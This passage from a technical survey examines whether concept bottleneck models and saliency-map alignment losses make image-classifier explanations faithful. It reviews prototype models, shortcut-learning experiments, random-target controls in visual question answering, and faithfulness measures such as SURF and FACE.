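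People can also correct the table. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on pairs of coloured digits after mislabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then showed one digit but had the label of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

On faces, the PGCM got 78.5% of concepts and 83.0% of classes right, compared with 81.3% and 84.0% for a standard CBM. On birds it matched the standard CBM, with 90.0% of concepts and 63.4% of species correct. But the bird result doesn't test locality, because the whole photograph was treated as a single part. The model had 350 prototypes for 200 species, so each could stand for one kind of bird and supply that bird's usual concepts, much like the species lookup found in ordinary CBMs. Colamonaco and colleagues also ran the bird experiment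 on features from a network already trained to recognise the species, so these prototypes had no pixel images.

### Exact for what, and at what price

The accuracy figures in the table come from different data and training methods, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Design | What is exact | What remains approximate | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Each prototype's activation is the peak of its own map | The concept map, from 10 of 2,000 prototypes; the link from grid to pixels | Birds: 78.6%, ordinary network 78.8% (ResNet-18) |
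| *SL-CBM* | The class map is a weighted sum of the concept maps | The link from maps to concept scores; the link from grid to pixels | Birds: 60.9%, post-hoc CBM 58.9% |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv | Concept scores are pooled maps, and class scores are weighted sums of them | The link from grid to pixels | ImageNet, sparse: 75.3%, ordinary network 74.4% |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Pixels add up to concepts, and concepts to class scores | The effect of removing a pixel or concept; the names | ImageNet: less than 3% below the same network without concepts |
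| Colamonaco and colleagues | Pixels outside a given mask have no effect on that part's concepts | The choice of mask; the location within a part | Faces: 83.0%, ordinary network 84.7% |

The face version of the PGCM gives the strongest guarantee that a "red wing" score is based on the wing, provided that a reliable segmentation of the parts exists. FaCT needs no segmentation and traces the evidence back to the pixels, but the user has to find out which of its thousands of concepts, if any, means "red wing". SALF-CBM has named concepts and shows fully how the concept map determines the class, but it doesn't show which pixels determined the value of each cell in the map.

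Training named concept scores on top of a B-cos network could make the concept maps exact down to the pixels, but none of these five studies tried that combination. If such a model were trained with class-level bird labels, its exact map for "red wing" might well highlight the head, as the small-patch networks' maps did, because neither B-cos layers nor pooling makes the network rely on the wing rather than the head.

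## Does alignment make the explanation truer to how the model decides?

Training a network with a loss on its saliency maps can make it rely more on the right part of an image, but the maps usually improve more than the network does. In a controlled comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) found that such losses raised the share of saliency on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing only the explanation, and not the network, can bring the explanation closer to the network's predictions, though the result may look less sensible to a person.

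### Changing the network or changing its description

If a CBM computes its "red wing" score from the head and the map highlights the head, the map is already faithful. The problem is that the score depends on the head instead of the wing.

If retraining the network with an alignment loss works, the score comes from the wing and the map moves there too. The new map is no more faithful than the old one, but it shows evidence that a person would accept. If the loss moves only the map, the explanation becomes less faithful, because it points to the wing while the score still comes from the head.

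The alternative is to leave the network's weights unchanged and describe them better, for instance by renaming the score "blackbird's head". That makes the explanation truer, but the network still doesn't use the wing.

The case for retraining depends on three premises: the map shows what the concept score depends on, the target region contains the right evidence for the concept, and the class prediction depends on the concept score. If all three hold, a user who reads "red wing, visible here, therefore a red-winged blackbird" gets a true account of the decision. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

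### Does the network change along with its map?

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the item. In the training images, a shortcut also predicted the item: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in 95% of images in the strongest version, but only by chance in the main test.

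They compared four training terms, all of which use the object's outline. Two act on the saliency map. One of these penalises saliency outside the object, and the other pulls the whole map towards the outline. The other two terms edit the training images. One leaves only the object visible and trains the network to still predict the right class, while the other hides the object and trains the network to give an uncertain answer.

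Showing only the object worked best. It raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, mainly when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the object. The two map losses improved the maps most, but their accuracy gains were small and inconsistent. Even those gains may be overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each term using accuracy on the same test they report.

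They also measured accuracy on images that contained only the object ($A_{\text{FG}}$) or only the shortcut ($A_{\text{SC}}$), and took the difference:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{FG}} - A_{\text{SC}}.$$

A network that gets 60% right from the object alone and 80% from the square alone has a $\Phi$ of −0.2, so it depends mainly on the shortcut. Training on object-only images raised $\Phi$ most reliably. Part of that rise is expected because the network was trained on such images, but its accuracy on shortcut-only images also became less dominant.

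The map losses used the plain gradient during training. Dembinsky and colleagues then made maps with the plain gradient and five saliency methods that training had not used. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also build on the gradient, improved in much the same way. The gains were weaker and less consistent for the three methods that alter the image and measure how the output changes: occlusion, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's responses) and SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of features). If the network had fully switched to using the object, those three methods should have shown it too.

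A removal test also gives reason for caution. It checks whether removing the pixels that a map ranks highest changes the output earlier and more strongly than removing the rest. In one case, a network trained with all four terms became more accurate without the shortcut, and did better from the object alone and worse from the square alone. Its maps favoured the object but did worse on the removal test. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had changed more than the network had. The untreated network's maps had done well because they marked the square that it used, so maps can score lower on this test even when the network's behaviour has improved.

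Training can change a network's maps substantially while its accuracy barely moves, so neither one is a reliable guide to the other.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, examined the same relation for single predictions in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. For 4 million answers about computer-generated scenes, they recorded whether the answer was right, how well the explanation matched the objects that mattered, and how well the explanation did on removal tests. Among explanations that did well on those tests, the model was right about 90% of the time when the match was best and about 12.5% of the time when it was worst. Among explanations that did badly, the match had almost no relation to accuracy.

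Ying and colleagues conclude that supervision helps by making faithful explanations more sensible, though they note that the trend may not be causal. Their best method doesn't fully fit this account. It combined the four kinds of term described above and raised accuracy on shifted data from 36.8% to 43.8%, but the average rank correlation between its explanations and the human ones fell from 0.29 to 0.23.

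### What a bad target does

An alignment loss also needs a target that marks the right evidence. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues tested several targets for an image classifier's Grad-CAM maps. One came from Segment Anything (SAM), a general model that outlines objects without information about the task. Another was the brightness of each pixel. Their own method, ALIGN, learns a mask during training. The averages here cover their eight sets of photographs.

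| Target for the map | Average accuracy (%) | Sets with higher accuracy than no target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | – |
| SAM outlines | 82.1 | 2 of 8 |
| Pixel brightness | 82.4 | 4 of 8 |
| ALIGN's learned mask | 84.2 | 6 of 8 |

Using SAM's outlines as the target lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets, and even pixel brightness was a better target than the outlines on six of the eight. Hong and colleagues write that both fixed targets improved performance over training without a target, but their accuracy figures mostly contradict this. The version without a target still penalised inconsistent and widely spread maps, so the comparison concerns the choice of target, not whether training on maps helps.

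In theory, a mask can be too tight. If it excludes a feature that carries extra information about the class, the best possible predictor restricted to the mask makes more errors on familiar data than one that can use all the relevant features. A target mask for "striped wing" that covered only the shoulder would have this problem.

ALIGN trains the masker and the classifier in turn. With $M(x)$ as the mask and $f_y$ as the predicted probability of the true class, the masker tries to bring

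$$f_y\big(x\odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x\odot(1-M(x))\big)$$

close to 1, where $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The class should be obvious from the highlighted area and unrecognisable from the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth.

This objective rewards the masker for finding whatever the classifier uses. If the classifier had learned to rely on the coloured square, the best mask would mark the square, and the alignment loss would then reinforce the shortcut. Aligning a map with such a target can make it more faithful without making the network rely on better evidence.

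Tests on new data are somewhat reassuring. Hong and colleagues trained on each of four photo collections in turn and tested on the other three. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 pairings, but in one of the other four its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 83.2% for the best method.

Human targets seem to help more than automatic ones. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) replaced its automatic targets with human-labelled ones, and accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 39.0% to 45.4% for one photo collection and from 46.6% to 56.8% for another. Keeping the automatic targets but training on SmoothGrad maps instead of Grad-CAM maps gave 44.5% and 50.2%, so for the first collection, changing the saliency method helped almost as much as using human-labelled targets.

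All of these targets mark whole objects, but concept targets have to separate the parts of one object, which leaves more room for error. For instance, LCBM's automatic targets can contain shortcuts from the species labels.

### When the wrong target works just as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) showed in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* that a benefit from alignment need not come from the target. They retested two visual question answering methods that make answers more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. HINT trains the network to rank regions as people do. SCR penalises the network when an irrelevant region influences the correct answer more than a relevant one does.

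The test set had different answer frequencies from the training set. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in training but not in the test, a network that relies on the most common training answer will fail. Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods with human targets, with reversed targets that marked the irrelevant regions, and with random targets.

| Targets | HINT, test accuracy (%) | SCR, test accuracy (%) |
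|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Without either method, the network reached 40.1%. The differences between targets were not statistically significant, and the versions of each method were right or wrong on the same questions at least about 90% of the time.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the losses work by making the network rely less on the answer frequencies it learned in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. On a dataset with the same answer frequencies in training and test, test accuracy also fell, from 64.4% to between 59% and 62%. They then replaced the grounding loss with a term that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. With this term applied to only 1% of the training data, the network reached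 48.9% accuracy.

The human targets had some effect on grounding. Shrestha and colleagues measured the share of correct answers whose most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones. This share was lowest with human targets, but it was still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR.

Later work has narrowed this result without overturning it. Ying and colleagues repeated the random-target control with their combined method. On generated scenes, accuracy under shifted answer frequencies was 43.8% with human targets, 33.3% with random ones and 36.8% without any, so the content of the targets mattered. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map loss, because two of the method's four terms hide or keep regions according to the target, and hiding random regions can remove the object the question is about. On the same three datasets, the losses of HINT and SCR gave no significant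 improvement over the best baseline, even with human targets.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, attribute the problem to the training data. VQA models often receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. The usual method of marking relevant objects uses only their position. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 also matched in content. If a question asks about a cow that the detector has labeled a horse, the loss trains the network to answer "cow" by attending to an object labeled "horse".

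Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data and marked only objects whose content matched. They then tested on questions with shifted answer frequencies and complete information. The gain from each method over the same network without a grounding loss was:

| Method | Usual targets (points) | Corrected data and targets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Aligning attention weights | −0.7 | 3.6 |
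| HINT | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| SCR | 0.2 | 1.8 |

With the corrected training data but position-based marking, VisFIS gained 3.9 points, so accurate marking accounted for part of the improvement.

A target can therefore matter a great deal, but an accuracy gain alone doesn't show that it did. The same doubt applies to concept losses, because a penalty that concentrates every concept map could make a bird model more robust no matter where it concentrated them.

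### Does the class prediction use the named concepts?

Even a perfectly grounded "red wing" score doesn't explain the predicted species if the class prediction doesn't depend on it. LCBM's class prediction does depend on the concept scores, because they are its only input. A CEM's may not, since blurring a body part could change the predicted species while barely changing the displayed score. Aligning the CEM's concept maps would not stop its class prediction from bypassing the scores.

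A strict bottleneck can also meet the premise with concepts that mean nothing. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* shows how, under simplifying assumptions. Suppose a network describes an image with two features, $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and computes a class score of $2a_1 - a_2 = 5$. Someone mixes the features arbitrarily and gives the mixtures names:

$$\text{"grey wing"} = a_1 + a_2 = 4, \qquad \text{"curved beak"} = a_1 - a_2 = 2.$$

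A label predictor with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 gives $0.5\times4 + 1.5\times2 = 5$ and reproduces the original class score for every other image too. The prediction depends entirely on the two "concepts", but neither is related to wings or beaks.

The general proof assumes that the features lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions and that there are at least $m$ random mixtures, which lets the label predictor undo the mixing exactly. Because $m$ may be far smaller than the number of features, a modest number of meaningless concepts can be enough for this. The study's experiments confirmed that random projections can reach competitive accuracy.

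The study uses "faithful" differently from how it has been used so far. It calls a concept projection faithful if its scores recover the true concepts on the task's images, whether or not they describe how the original network decides. A "red wing" score that was based on the bird's head but always correct would therefore count as faithful.

It identifies two main causes of failure. One is learning concepts from a separate dataset whose images look different. If $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the average concept error on that dataset and $J_{\text{task}}$ the error on the task, a standard result from domain adaptation gives

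$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two sets of images are, $\Omega$ allows for limited data, and $\lambda$ is the error of the best single rule for both sets. To estimate $d$, the study trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does this easily, the concept scores may be unreliable. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, and the sets may differ in ways that don't affect the concept, such as image sharpness.

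The other cause is systematic error in labels from vision-language models. Random mistakes can cancel out over many images, but if the labeller always reports "sky" and "clouds" together, the projection learns to conflate them.

### How well does an explanation reproduce the output?

Instead of asking whether an explanation looks right, one can use it to predict what the network will output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), developed such a test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), for methods that discover concepts in a finished network without labels. These methods give the user a set of concepts for each class and a weight for how much each one matters. SURF adds them up in the simplest possible way. If $P_{ik}(h)$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$ in the features $h$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its weight, the reconstructed class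 score is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,P_{ik}(h).$$

SURF then compares the reconstruction with the network's real output for all $C$ classes over $N$ images. It averages the error in the class scores $y_i$ and, after a softmax, the error in the probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{score error} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_x\sum_i |y_i-\hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_x\sum_i|p_i-\hat{p}_i|.$$

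If the network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes, and the explanation assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2. The most likely class is the same in both, so a test that checked only the top class would miss the difference.

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two earlier measures on explanations of known quality. A perfect explanation used the network's own last-layer weights. They next randomised the importance weights, then the concepts as well. The first three columns of figures give the share of images for which the reconstruction's top class matches the network's.

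| Explanation | Measure from ICE (%) | Measure from ConceptSHAP (%) | SURF (%) | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 9.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Random importance weights | 100 | 9.0 | 97.5 | 0.86 |
| Everything random | 3.3 | 97.6 | 1.3 | 0.88 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importance weights, so wrong weights don't change its score. The measure from ConceptSHAP, another concept-discovery method, trains a small network to rebuild the features, and it gave the random explanation a far higher score than the perfect one. SURF's own top-class figure also barely changed when the importance weights were random, so SURF needs the other errors as well.

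Seven published methods then explained an object-recognition ResNet-50 using five concepts per class. MCD, by Vielhaben and colleagues, matched the network's top class in 99.4% of images, but its probability error was 0.43. The error was 0.63 for ICE and 0.88 for CRAFT, which factorises the network's features into concepts. Sparse autoencoders did best, at 0.20. Kumar and Ahuja object that a user can't interpret the remainder that MCD adds to its concepts. An improved version of MCD had been claimed to be more faithful based on a deletion test, but under SURF it beat the original only when both used few concepts.

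SURF is stricter than some uses require. Most of the seven methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF also applies them to images of every other class. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a main reason for the large errors. Someone who only wants to know why a photograph of a piano received the label "piano" may not mind if the explanation mispredicts the score for "crab".

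They also reject deletion tests altogether. They make the usual objection that deletion creates unfamiliar inputs, and argue that no one knows how to remove one concept without disturbing others. But SURF can't replace tests on the image, because it starts from the features in the last layer and doesn't test which pixels produced them. A linear CBM explained by its own scores and weights would have no error under SURF, even if it read every wing concept from the bird's head. Such models are deliberately excluded from the measure, because in a CBM the explanation is part of the model.

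### Fitting the concepts to the predictions

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, improve the explanation without touching the network. Methods such as CRAFT and ICE take the matrix $A$ of features from many images and approximate it as $UW^{\top}$. Each column of $W$ is a concept, $U$ records how strongly each image shows it, and no entry is negative. A close approximation can still change the prediction, if the small part it loses happens to matter to the classifier. FACE therefore adds a penalty for changed predictions:

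$$\min_{U,W\ge0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^{\top})\big),$$

where $h$ is the network's fixed last part, with a softmax applied to its output. This loss aligns the explanation with the network, whereas the losses on saliency maps align the network with a target.

In one comparison, the network still classified every image correctly when it received FACE's approximated features. With CRAFT's features it recognised only 40% of the trains. Bhusal and colleagues also deleted concepts in order of importance, and separately added them to an empty representation. Higher is better in both tests, and these results are for a ResNet-34:

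| Method | ImageNet, adding | ImageNet, deleting | COCO, adding | COCO, deleting | Faces, adding | Faces, deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.883 | 0.632 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.691 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

These tests are better evidence than FACE's lower KL divergence because they differ from the training objective. But they are the kind of deletion tests that Kumar and Ahuja distrust, and FACE was not among the seven methods they benchmarked.

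The theoretical guarantee is loose on ImageNet. Pinsker's inequality limits the probability error that SURF measures to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. FACE's average divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet therefore allows an error of up to 0.33, and CRAFT's 0.240 allows up to 0.35. On faces, with only four classes, FACE's divergence of 0.021 gives a more useful limit of 0.10.

On ImageNet and COCO, a $\lambda$ of $10^{-5}$ clearly improved both tests, but from about $10^3$ the results dropped sharply, and on ImageNet the accuracy on approximated features also fell. On faces, the results kept improving up to about $10^5$. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching a whole distribution is harder with many classes. A large $\lambda$ also does little to make training preserve the features themselves, since many different sets of features produce the same class scores.

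The more faithful concepts were sometimes less intuitive. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, but FACE highlighted facial features, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. If they are right, FACE's explanation is better even though it looks wrong, and using a loss to move the map onto the hair would be an attempt to change the network. Covering the hair and the face in turn would test their interpretation. They list as a limitation that they did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts.

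### A test that would count

A convincing test of an alignment loss would compare at least three copies of the same concept model. The first is trained without the loss, the second with the correct regions as targets, and the third with wrong regions of the same size. For birds, the wrong regions should also lie on the bird. Each wing concept could be given the tail region, for example. Otherwise the model with correct targets could score better just because its maps stay off the background. The strength of the loss has to be chosen on images that are not used in the comparison.

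The removal test should cover the relevant part and an unrelated part on held-out photographs and compare the falls in the concept score. In this example the figures are invented:

| Training | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map loss | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Correct targets | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Wrong targets | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The correct targets raise the difference by 0.17, but the wrong ones also raise it by 0.04, so only the remaining 0.13 can count as an effect of marking the right regions. A saliency method that the loss didn't use, preferably one that alters the image, should show the same ordering.

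Placing the birds on new backgrounds would show whether a concept score depends on the scenery, but not whether a "red wing" score comes from the head, because the head and the wing move together. Testing for that requires images of birds with exchanged parts, such as those Bader and colleagues generated.

Correcting concept scores by hand tests whether the class prediction depends on them. If it does, replacing wrong scores with the true values should improve the prediction, and deliberately entering wrong values should make it worse. The test doesn't involve the pixels, so it can't show which part of the image a score comes from.

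Published methods have passed some parts of this test:

| Part of the test | Passed | Partly passed or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or random targets | Ying and colleagues, for four terms combined | HINT and SCR failed. ALIGN beat the brightness target on all eight sets, once by only 0.01 points |
| Saliency methods not used in training | – | The map losses in Dembinsky and colleagues: yes for gradient methods, less for methods that alter the image |
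| Removal on new images | Object-only training in Dembinsky and colleagues, for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds | Jeon and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues: larger falls, but no unrelated part as a control |
| Shifted images | Ross and colleagues, for grey squares; Ying and colleagues, for answer frequencies | ALIGN: best in 8 of 12 pairings. Agarwal and colleagues: large gains, hardly any from the map loss |
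| Correcting concepts | Espinosa Zarlenga, without any loss on the maps | *SL-CBM*: predictions improved, possibly because of the scale of its scores |

Most of the clear passes come from models that don't predict named concepts, and Dembinsky and colleagues' pass came from editing the training images rather than from a map loss. Of the parts still missing for concept models, the random-target control would take the least work to add. Jeon and colleagues would only need to train a second version of their model with the target maps shuffled between concepts, then run the blanking test they have already used.
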